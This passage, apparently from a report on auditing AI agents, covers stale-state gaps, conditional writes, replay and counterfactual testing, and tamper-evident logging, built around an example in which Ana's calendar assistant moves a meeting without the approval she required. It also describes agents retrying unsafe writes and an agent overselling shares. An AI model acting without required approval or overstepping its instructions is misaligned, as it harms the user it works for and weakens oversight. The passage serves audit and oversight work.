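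### The gap between checking and acting

Ordering the records shows how long the assistant relied on its copy of the calendar. The calendar can change during this delay, which security researchers call the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) carried out the first study of such gaps in AI agents, *Mind the Gap*. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office environments, and removed those that tested prompt injection or needed only one tool call. They judged that in 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, an agent would read something and later act on the assumption that it hadn't changed. They counted tasks where a change in between could make the action wrong, whether or not one did.

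They then tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checking and acting reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model answers, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to run in between.

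With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. In a set of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, too few to say much about how well the defences work together. The evidence that the gap shrank is stronger, but fused tools don't suit every task. Ana wanted the assistant to stop and ask between reading her calendar and moving the review, which a fused tool would not allow.

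Few researchers have followed this up. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, lists only two papers on the problem. The second covers agents that use web browsers. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was planning. Some changes moved a button or covered it with an advertisement, some altered a price or the number of items in stock, and some made a login code expire.

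All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that clicked on screen coordinates were easily diverted when the layout moved, while those that selected a named element of the page often coped. Selecting the right element didn't help when the data changed. In one test, the agent had been told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had planned the purchase. The agent no longer had a reason to press the button, even though it was still the right button for buying the ticket, just as by 09:02:00 there was no longer a reason to move Ana's review.

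Jiang and colleagues also built a check that monitors the page during planning and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. It shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second but doesn't remove it, because the page can still change after the final check.

### Writes that depend on a version

A service can close the gap between checking a single item and changing it by doing both in one step. In a *conditional write*, the program sends the version identifier it last saw, and the service refuses the change if the item's identifier is now different. The IETF's *RFC 7232* (2014), a web standard, describes this as a way to prevent "lost updates", in which one program accidentally overwrites another's work.

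Google's *Get specific versions of resources* explains how this works in Google Calendar. The program puts the event's etag in the request's If-Match header. If the event hasn't changed, the edit succeeds and the event gets a new etag. Otherwise the service returns error 412, "Precondition failed".

An etag check wouldn't have stopped the assistant. It was moving the budget review, so it would have sent the review's etag from 09:00:45. Nobody had edited the review since then, so the etag would have matched and the service would have accepted the move. The client call's etag had changed, but the service wouldn't have checked it. The service would have refused the move only if someone had edited the review itself, for example if Ana had moved it to 15:30 at 09:01:30.

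An auditor can still learn from a successful conditional write that the review hadn't changed between the read and the move, without comparing clocks. When a write is refused with error 412, Google's sample program fetches the latest version, applies its own edit and tries again. A harness that did the same would turn a refusal into a successful edit without asking the model to reconsider. A 412 followed almost immediately by a success would suggest that this had happened.

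Mail may not offer the same protection. Google's Gmail documentation describes no If-Match check for messages or labels, according to a guide by Muhammad on the website of the software company Nylas.

Other checks could cover more than one item. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for agents that edit shared files. Before accepting a write, the system compares everything the agent has read with the current files. If anything has changed, it rejects the write and returns the current file with a list of what is out of date. A calendar with this rule would have rejected the assistant's move, because the client call was among the items the assistant had read. It would also have rejected the move if the organiser had only corrected a typo in the call's description.

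Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this trade-off on a PostgreSQL database with sixteen kinds of operation, such as deleting files and granting access rights. They changed the data just before each write, sometimes in a way that made the action unsafe and sometimes harmlessly:

| Check at the moment of writing | Unsafe writes accepted | Harmless changes that caused a refusal |
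|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% of all writes | None |
| Nothing in the database has changed | None | 100% |
| The item's version is the same | None | 80% |
| The conditions for the action still hold | None | None |

The last check, which seems the best of the three, works only if someone has written down the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and it missed all five. In two of these, the change was in a different table, and the other two checks missed it too. For example, an agent was about to delete a file because nothing used it, and another program then registered a use of it in a separate table. The file's version stayed the same, as the budget review's did when the client call moved.

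Adding the second table to the condition stopped deletions when the other program had already saved its change, but all 100 deletions went through when the two programs overlapped. To prevent that, both programs had to take the same lock before acting. For Ana's calendar, the organiser's update and the assistant's move would both need to lock her Thursday, but Google's guide to conditional changes doesn't describe such a lock.

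The harness should also supply the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the harness recorded the number at the time of the read. Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the database accepted the write. Larger models may copy the number more reliably, but a harness that supplies it avoids the risk.

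A model may retry an action after it has been refused. When the refusal notice reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy, the models retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. When the notice named the condition that had failed and gave the current value, they retried in 1.6% of cases. If an auditor finds repeated attempts, it is worth checking the wording of the refusal before blaming the model.

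### Who made the change?

An auditor who has put the events in order still has to find out who took each action, since a service may log the assistant's edits under Ana's name. Some services now record the agent separately, as Google does in its calendar log. Slack, the workplace messaging service, adds "acting_agent: Slackbot" to the detailed entry when its built-in assistant, Slackbot, acts for a user, such as by editing a shared document. Where a service has no such field, a session identifier can help, provided the assistant signed in separately from Ana.

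Many assistants also use *sub-agents*, separate runs of a model that each handle part of a job. They are harder to tell apart because they often share the main assistant's access to a service. The logs would then show Ana's account and the assistant's name, but not which sub-agent sent the request.

| Who moved the review | What a service's log might show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
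| Ana | Her account and her browser session | Nothing, if the log reliably marks agents |
| The assistant | Her account, with an agent field, program name or separate session | The assistant's context |
| A sub-agent | The same as for the assistant | The harness's record of which run made the call, and that run's context |

The distinction matters because each run can have different information. *CoAgent* (2026) describes systems in which every agent has a private context and decides only from what it has gathered there. Suppose Ana's main assistant has her 20 February instruction to ask first, and it tells a sub-agent to "sort out Thursday's clash". The sub-agent reads the calendar at 09:00:45 and moves the review at 09:02:00. An auditor who opens the main assistant's context finds Ana's instruction and concludes that the model ignored it. The sub-agent's context shows that it never received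 the instruction.

The auditor can find this out only if the harness recorded which run made each tool call, which run started that run, and the exact text that passed between them. That text is a message in Lamport's sense, so the auditor can follow the chain from Ana's instruction to the main assistant and see that it ended there.

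## Can re-running the assistant on the recovered state show why it acted?

After recovering what Ana's assistant received and putting the events in order, an auditor can run the assistant again to see what it does. Engineers use *replay* for three different exercises, which support different conclusions.

In *playback*, the harness runs again but gets the recorded output whenever it would call the model or a tool. It would receive the model's recorded request to move the budget review and handle it as it did on 2 March. This tests the harness, and can show, for example, that a faulty rule allowed the move without approval, or that the code that assembles the context left out a stored memory. It can't explain why the model requested the move, because the request comes from the record and the model doesn't run.

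*Asking again* means sending the same model the same context, preferably many times, to find out how often it moves the review. If it does so in most runs, the original action was typical, and other users can expect the same. If it does so once in 50 runs, a developer who tries the context two or three times will probably see nothing wrong.

A *counterfactual test* also runs the model many times, but changes one fact in some of the runs, such as the time of the client call. If the model moves the review much less often in those runs, that fact influences the action, which neither playback nor asking again can show.

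Reading the transcript cannot show why the assistant acted either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished run cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step responsible for a failure, is only about 14%.

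### What a faithful playback requires

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system that plays a recorded run back to a chosen point and then lets the agents continue live. They give four conditions for the playback to be faithful:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as in the original run.
2. Given the same state and the same recorded output, the software always takes the same next step.
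3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The system returns a recorded output only after checking that the new request has the same position and content as the original one. If they differ, it stops.

The model and the outside services don't need to be predictable, because their outputs come from the record. In Ana's case, an update to the harness since 2 March would violate the first condition, and failing to save the 09:00:45 reply would violate the third.

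Playing back a success message doesn't repeat the change it reports. Suppose the auditor plays back "event moved to 16:00" and then lets the assistant continue with a test copy of the calendar. If the review is still at 14:00 in that copy, the assistant may try to move it again. The auditor has to move the review in the copy too, or start from a copy taken after the move.

Luan and colleagues tried their system on 536 failed runs, with the model at its most deterministic setting. Restarting a task from the beginning reproduced the failure in 67.97% of attempts. Playing the run back to the point of failure and then continuing live raised this to 80.78%. The gain was larger for long playbacks, but 71% of the runs had only two or three steps to play back. Everything after the playback could still vary. In one run, Wikipedia had originally answered a request normally, but during the replay it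 returned an error for too many requests.

Successful runs were also unstable. When the researchers repeated 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. If Ana's auditor re-ran the assistant once and it behaved well, that would be weak evidence that anyone had fixed the fault.

### Why hosted models give different answers to the same request

A model writes text one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the system always takes the token with the highest score, so the same context should always produce the same text, but on a provider's servers it often doesn't.

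The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a much smaller difference than this can decide which one the model writes, and all the later text builds on that token.

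The order of addition can depend on other customers' requests, because servers process requests in batches and the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that changing server load, and therefore batch size, is the main reason nearly all hosted models' outputs vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for one batch and still depend on which batch a request joins.

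Answers can also change when the server reuses saved calculations for the beginning of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports this effect in tests that sent every request alone, which ruled out batching as the cause. An auditor who sends Ana's long context twice may trigger it, because the server may have saved part of the work from the first request.

*CoRun* (2026) cites hosted models whose task scores differed by up to 70% between the best and worst of several supposedly deterministic runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a different control, a fixed *seed* (a starting number meant to make random choices repeatable). A hosted model reproduced none of four comparable calls, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls is a very small sample, and the host may have ignored the seed.

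Providers could remove the effect of batching. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's code gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but the server handled about 61.5% less work. *LLM-42* (January 2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a smaller slowdown, with delays of 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal level, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for earlier deterministic modes.

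This would help Ana's auditor only if the provider had used such a mode on 2 March. Otherwise the new runs would agree with one another but might not match the original. Some models also reject the temperature setting. For example, requests that set it can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). For most hosted assistants, an auditor therefore has to repeat each run and compare how often an action occurs.

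### When the model has changed or gone

The model may no longer be available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail, and Anthropic has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. It scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its own interface on 30 November 2026. If Ana's assistant used that model, an auditor could have questioned it in March but probably not on 9 December, unless another cloud platform still offered it. Anthropic has kept some retired models available, such as Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026.

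Playback needs only the recorded outputs, so it still works after a model is no longer available. Running a newer model shows how the newer model behaves, which may be quite different from how the original behaved. If the assistant used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the auditor can run the same version as long as somebody keeps a copy.

A model's name doesn't always identify its version. Luan and colleagues requested "deepseek-v4-flash" throughout their study but could not confirm which version the server ran. A provider might change the model behind such a name between 2 March and the audit without the auditor noticing.

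Providers can also restrict what an auditor sends back to the model. Claude models return *thinking blocks*, which contain the model's reasoning, and the harness includes them in later requests. Blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If an outside auditor sends them from another account, the service drops them and still answers, so the auditor might think the model had received all of the original context.

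Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a harness edits an earlier message and then sends back a thinking block from a later turn. This could block a counterfactual test in which the auditor removes the clash from Ana's calendar reply. The auditor can avoid the error by deleting everything after the edited reply and letting the model continue from there. This also improves the test, since the original reasoning might mention the clash.

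### Liu and Lu's 71 failed runs

Playback avoids the model's variation but can still go wrong, as Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps that includes a phone, email, payments and music. The agent acts by writing short programs that call the apps. From an archive of 147 runs with a version of GPT-4o, they took all 71 that had failed and reran the recorded programs without calling a model.

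They replayed each run twice under the archive's declared settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, and twice more with the software's random numbers also reset before every step. This made 284 attempts. A run counted as a match only if both attempts agreed with the archive on the printed output, the changes to the databases and the verdict of AppWorld's own tests. They also counted how many runs matched on fewer checks:

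| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Logins caused most of the 26-run gap in the top row. The apps gave each login an access token with a partly random expiry time, so the printed expiry details differed. This stopped playback early in 25 runs. When Liu and Lu let those runs continue, 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict. The other had not finished after ten minutes, so its result is unknown.

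In four more runs, the output and verdict matched but the databases differed. The differences were in the phone app and included text messages and password-reset codes. AppWorld's tests missed these differences because they check what the task required rather than every stored value.

Which checks matter depends on the purpose of the replay. An auditor who only wants to know where Ana's meetings ended up can ignore a different expiry time in a login message. But if a live model will continue from that point, the message will be part of its context and could affect what it does.

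Matching databases were not always enough either. In one run, the two rebuilt versions agreed on every check and had identical database rows. Liu and Lu then sent both the same request for a password-reset code. The replies were the same, but the databases now differed because each version had generated a different code. The versions were at different points in their random-number sequences, which none of the checks covered. When Liu and Lu set both to the same point before the request, the difference disappeared.

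This is an example of *hidden state*, which affects what a system does next but isn't in the data being compared. Here it did no harm, since both codes could be valid. Hidden state in the same run's logins had a more serious effect. The run logged in 20 times and received 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but the same token every time when the random numbers were reset. Liu and Lu logged out with the latest token and then used the first one to change the user's playlists. This worked when the tokens were different, but when they were the same, logging out had cancelled the token and the app refused the change. The list of cancelled tokens was in the program's memory, not in the database.

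Ana's room booking could raise the same problem. Suppose the booking service reserves a room for ten minutes while someone fills in a form, and keeps these temporary reservations in memory rather than in the table of bookings. An auditor could rebuild the table exactly, and a request that failed on 2 March could still succeed in the re-run.

The order of the auditor's steps can also matter. When AppWorld's tests ran before the databases were exported, the export sometimes used the wrong database. If Liu and Lu had relied on those exports, matches would have fallen from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with the resets. An auditor should save a copy of the rebuilt data before running any checks.

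The study covers one old version of AppWorld and one set of archived runs, so its match rates don't apply to commercial assistants. Liu and Lu could not fully determine how the original software had handled random numbers. Resetting them before each step matched the archive better, but that doesn't prove the original software did so. The hidden-state examples come from a single run, and the study used no live model, so it can't show whether such differences would change an assistant's decisions. Liu and Lu also checked 12 runs in another test environment and found no differences, but they had chosen those runs to cover different tools, and most of the calls involved files.

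Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar fault in saved snapshots of 24 states from an environment where tools failed at random. The five copies restored from each snapshot always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The snapshots lacked the position in the random sequence, and saving it made all 24 match. An auditor should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run, because restored copies can share the same mistake.

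### Four ways to replay an agent

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses playback to test repairs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) presents DFAH, a framework for giving an agent the same task repeatedly and comparing the results. Shah's Causal Agent Replay and the benchmark in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) both run counterfactual tests.

| System | What it records | What it holds fixed | What it runs again |
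|---|---|---|---|
| Chronicle | Inputs and outputs of model calls, tool calls and routing decisions | Any recorded outputs the tester chooses | The remaining steps, with new code |
| DFAH, as tested | The final decision and the names of the tools, in order | The case, instructions, tools and settings | The whole task, three or eight times |
| Causal Agent Replay | The context, action and result at each step | The actions before the chosen step | The chosen step and everything after it, many times |
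| ReplayRCA | Every action and result in a simulated office | Everything before the chosen step | One replacement action, then the same agent, five times |

In one of Chronicle's six test incidents, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test plays back the model's faulty request and runs the repaired tool live to see whether it blocks the sale. In all six incidents, the test failed with the old tool and passed with the repaired one. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught 51 of them, and none of the others let the recorded unsafe action through. Full playback gave identical results 20 times, but the models in these incidents were simulated, so this doesn't show how well the method works with a real model.

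Ana's developer could use the same method to test a new rule that rereads the calendar before any change. The developer would replay the recorded request to move the review and run the rule on a copy of the calendar with the call already on Friday. If the rule blocks the move, the repair works for this case, whatever the model's reason for the request.

DFAH shows that whether repeated runs match depends on what the auditor compares. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of invented financial tasks. On one set of data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a faulty record, but only one also called the tool for alerting a person. The logs didn't reliably keep what the agent had sent to each tool, so runs with the same sequence of tools could still have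 sent different requests.

A run that asks Ana before moving the review can leave the same calendar as one that doesn't, so the auditor has to decide in advance what counts as the same action. The number of runs also affects how likely they are to all agree. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, even though the model is equally consistent in both cases.

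Causal Agent Replay can redo an action's random choice, force a different action, change a tool's result, edit the context or swap the model. Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so a harmless early step can seem to affect the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where redoing the choice still clearly changes the outcome. In a three-step simulation with a known cause, this rule found the right step. Shah tested the method only on such simulations and doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

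ReplayRCA also corrects for the chance that an agent succeeds on a second try without help. When Canale and Soulis went back to a random step in a failed run and repeated the agent's own action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore compare each proposed correction with a *placebo*, a set of runs that repeats the original action from the same step. Across 62 failures, corrections proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

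Even a successful correction may not identify the original mistake. In one run, an agent handled a customer's refunds but sent an incomplete email. Seven of the 13 models proposed a replacement email that led to success in all five re-runs, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two others made the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, which worked in three of five re-runs, compared with none for the placebo. Canale and Soulis accept both corrections because an effective intervention need not be at the root cause.

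### Testing the clash in Ana's calendar

Suppose the harness saved the context for 09:02:00, the model is still available, and the context didn't contain Ana's instruction to ask first. The auditor wants to know whether the assistant made the move because of the clash, and whether it didn't ask because the instruction was missing.

Each run uses a copy of the calendar, so Ana's real one doesn't change. The run starts just after the 09:00:45 reply and ends when the model tries to move the review, asks Ana, or finishes without doing either.

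The auditor could remove the clash by changing the client call's time to 11:00 on Thursday in the service's reply, which leaves almost everything else the same. The copy of the calendar needs the same change, in case the model reads it again. Using the reply the service would have given after 09:01:30 would also remove the clash, but the assistant had asked only for Thursday, so the call would disappear from the list and the model might react to the shorter list.

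The auditor also prepares versions with Ana's instruction put back. If this means editing an early message, the auditor may have to leave out later thinking blocks, and should then do so in all four versions. Each version runs 50 times. The counts here are invented:

| Calendar reply | Ana's instruction | Moved without asking | Asked first | Left the review alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as on 2 March | Missing, as on 2 March | 41 | 6 | 3 |
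| No overlap | Missing | 2 | 1 | 47 |
| Overlap | Restored | 4 | 44 | 2 |
| No overlap | Restored | 0 | 1 | 49 |

Without the overlap, moves made without asking fall from 41 (82%) to 2 (4%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 62 to 87 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. This is good evidence that seeing the overlap makes this model much more likely to make the move in this context. Restoring the instruction reduces moves made without asking from 41 to 4, and the assistant usually asks Ana instead. This supports the view that it didn't ask because the instruction was missing.

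The two reductions, 78 and 74 points, add up to more than the 82% they are meant to explain. This happens because a move without asking usually needs both the overlap and the missing instruction, so removing either one prevents it. Shah deals with such cases by using the *Shapley value*, which averages the effect of each cause with and without the other:

- Overlap: ½ × [(8 − 0) + (82 − 4)] = 43 points
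- Missing instruction: ½ × [(4 − 0) + (82 − 8)] = 39 points

Together these make 82 points. The developer would have reason to fix both faults, since they contributed about equally.

If removing the overlap had made no difference, the overlap could still have mattered. The context might also have contained a note that Ana prefers late meetings, and either reason alone could have been enough to prompt the move. The auditor would have to remove both to test this.

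The same method can test whether a claim's apparent source affected what the assistant did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same wrong statements either as the model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models openly corrected the statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the statements were attributed to one of those other sources. If the context had included the note "Ana doesn't mind if the budget review moves", the auditor could compare runs that attribute it to Ana with runs that attribute it to her colleague.

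None of these tests can recover the reasoning of the original run. The model moved the review in two of the 50 runs without an overlap, so something else can occasionally lead to the move, and that may have happened on 2 March. Even if the overlap was the cause, the model may have moved the review because it gave client calls priority, or because a summary included an instruction to keep the calendar free of clashes. Either reason would fit the counts. The model's explanations in the new runs describe those runs, and the original reasoning may not be available for comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, leaves out the text of its thinking by default and offers only a summary.

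The tests can still cast doubt on an explanation the assistant saved at the time. If the assistant wrote at 09:02:00 that it was moving the review because Ana prefers late meetings, but it almost never moves the review in re-runs without the overlap, that explanation is at best incomplete.

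## How can an auditor tell whether the record is complete and unaltered?

Suppose the provider of Ana's assistant gives the auditor the harness's log for 2 March. Just before the 09:02:00 move, the log has the entry "Ana approved the move". Ana is certain the assistant never asked her. Someone at the provider may have added the entry after she complained. The harness may have written it at the time by mistake, for example by counting an old "allow always" setting as an approval. Or Ana may have forgotten approving the move. If the log had no such entry, the auditor would still have to consider whether the harness had failed to record a real approval.

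A reliable log needs integrity, completeness and truth. *Integrity* means nobody has changed, removed or inserted an entry since the harness wrote the log. *Completeness* means the harness recorded everything relevant. *Truth* means each entry was correct when the harness wrote it. Cryptography can provide strong evidence of integrity, but it can't show that the entries were correct or that the harness recorded every relevant event.

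### Chaining the entries

Changing one character of a text produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a *hash chain*, the harness computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is entry number n, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. The first entry has no earlier hash, so h₀ is empty. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point.

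Suppose that the harness's original log had three entries, and that on 5 March someone changes "approval: none" in the second to "approval: Ana". The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Original entry | Hash in the log | Hash the auditor computes after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:00:45, read Thursday: review 14:00–15:00, call 14:30–15:30 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 09:02:00, move review to 16:00; approval: none | b09d | 42fa |
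| 3. 09:02:01, calendar's reply: moved | e583 | 916c |

The second entry now hashes to 42fa instead of b09d. The third entry's hash is calculated from that value, so it no longer matches either, although nobody changed the third entry. If the forger also replaces b09d with 42fa in the log, the second entry matches again but the third still doesn't. Removing the second entry or inserting another before the third would also break the chain, but cutting off the end would not, because the first two entries still match without the third.

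### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

Anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for AI agents, estimates that preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, and gives 10,000 records a day as an example of high activity. At those rates, a forger could rebuild a week's chain in about eight seconds. *Digital signatures*, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, would stop an outsider from doing this, but not an operator who holds the key.

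Keeping a copy of the latest hash outside the provider solves this problem. For example, the harness might send the third entry's hash, e583, to Ana's employer at 09:05 on 2 March. The provider can still rewrite its log on 5 March, but the third entry will then have the hash 916c, which won't match the employer's copy. If someone cuts off the third entry, no remaining entry will have the hash e583. The employer can make both checks without seeing Ana's calendar.

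The copied hash protects only what was in the log when the harness sent it. If the harness sends one hash each midnight, someone has almost 15 hours to alter the entry from 09:02:00 before a hash covers it. Sending hashes more often shortens that period.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a way to date documents that is meant to work even if the dating service is dishonest. A customer sends the service only the document's hash, so the text stays private. The service returns a signed certificate with the date, the hash and data from the previous customer's certificate. It later tells the customer who made the next request.

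To back-date a document, the service would have to include its hash in the certificate that followed the false date, but another customer already has that certificate. A sceptic can ask that customer for it, then the next customer, and so on. The only remaining fraud Haber and Stornetta could see was a fake chain long enough to exhaust anyone who checked it.

They also proposed a scheme with no central service, in which the document's hash selects *k* people at random to sign and date it. If half of all participants were willing to sign a false date and *k* were 40, a forger would need to try about a trillion (2⁴⁰) hashes to find one that selected only dishonest signers.

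Both methods show that a document existed by a certain date, but not when someone wrote it. If the provider invents an entry about 2 March and has it time-stamped on 9 March, the false entry carries a genuine stamp, though the seven-day gap would be a warning sign. For a log, time-stamping works best as part of writing each entry.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check when an auditor needs only one entry from a large log. To connect that entry to the latest hash, the auditor has to recompute the hash of every later entry. In a log of a million entries, that means half a million hashes on average.

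A *Merkle tree* combines the hashes in pairs instead. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four entries, the hash at the top, called the *root*, is:

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, hashes c and d together, hashes H(a ‖ b) together with the result, and checks that this gives the root. A log of four entries needs two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a million entries need about 20, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

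Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested combining many people's documents in one hash tree and printing the root in a newspaper. Libraries would keep copies of the newspaper, so a forger would have to alter it in many places. A company could keep its own records in a chain and send an outside service only the final hash for each period. The provider of Ana's assistant could do the same without disclosing anyone's mail or meetings.

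In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach adapted Merkle trees for logs kept by an untrusted operator. Their system needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a test log of 80 million events, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

Crosby and Wallach's design also addresses an operator who keeps two logs. The operator could show Ana a log with "approval: none" and the auditor one with "approval: Ana", and each would pass every internal check. Ana and the auditor can discover this only by comparing the roots they received. If they received them at different times, the roots will differ because the log has grown, so the operator has to prove that the later log contains the earlier one. In one of their examples, an auditor has a root from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The operator supplies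 five hashes, which the auditor can use to recompute both roots and confirm that the first three entries are the same.

The operator can also prove that a search result leaves nothing out. Suppose the harness marks every entry that changes a calendar, and the tree's hashes include the marks. When the auditor asks for all calendar changes on 2 March, the operator can prove that the result includes every entry marked as a calendar change for that date. The proof doesn't cover changes that the harness failed to mark or record. Somebody also has to check, because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can alter it without being caught.

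### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's draft applies a hash chain to AI agents. It requires 12 fields in every record. For the move of Ana's budget review, they might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| record_id, session_id | Unique labels for the record and the session |
| timestamp | 09:02:00 on 2 March 2026 |
| agent_id, agent_version | The assistant and its software version |
| trust_level | How well the assistant's identity has been verified, from L0 to L4 |
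| action_type | "tool_call"; the other six types include "tool_response", "decision" and "delegation" |
| action_detail | The name of the calendar tool and a hash of the request |
| outcome | "success"; the alternatives are "failure", "timeout", "denied" and "escalated" |
| record_phase | Whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action |
| parent_record_id, prev_hash | The previous record's label and hash |

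Optional fields include the model's name, a description of any human intervention, a digital signature and a time stamp from an outside authority. Before hashing a record, the software puts it into a fixed format so that a stray space can't change the hash.

The draft requires the log to store hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. An auditor with only these records could not tell that Ana's meetings overlapped. But if the provider had saved the 09:00:45 reply in a separate system, the auditor could use its hash in the log to check that nobody had altered it.

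A log written entirely after the event can falsely show that a safety check took place beforehand. The record_phase field, which Sharif added in August, addresses this weakness. The draft requires the recorder to log a refusal, or a decision to consult a human, before the action would take place. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires an advance record of any action that changes outside data. If the harness then crashes, the auditor can still see what it was about to do. But the recorder fills in this field itself, so the auditor can't rely on it unless an outside time stamp supports it. Sharif estimates that requesting a time stamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends requesting them in batches.

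In the draft, each session has its own chain that doesn't link to any earlier session, so an operator could remove a whole session without breaking a chain. An outside list of session hashes would expose the removal. The draft also requires that timestamps never go backwards within a session. If the harness's clock were 90 seconds fast and someone corrected it mid-session, the log could fail this check without any tampering.

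*Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF's page for the March version of Sharif's draft lists it as an individual submission with no formal standing in the standards process. A product that advertises compliance with the draft therefore claims to follow one author's proposal, not an adopted standard.

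Several other drafts compete with it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep separate records, linked by a shared identifier. Their draft, dated 7 September, is also an individual submission. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had asked the IETF for a meeting to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July.

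### Files missing from Copilot's log

A log can pass every integrity check and still be incomplete, as the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot was in 2025. The log is supposed to list the files that Copilot uses. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, published by the security company Pistachio, reports that Pistachio's Zack Korman noticed a gap on 4 July. Copilot sometimes read a file and returned information from it, but the log did not show this. Korman had been testing a product rather than looking for flaws, and concluded that this could happen by chance in ordinary use.

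Microsoft fixed the problem on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. A few days later, Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot again and found that the log listed the files.

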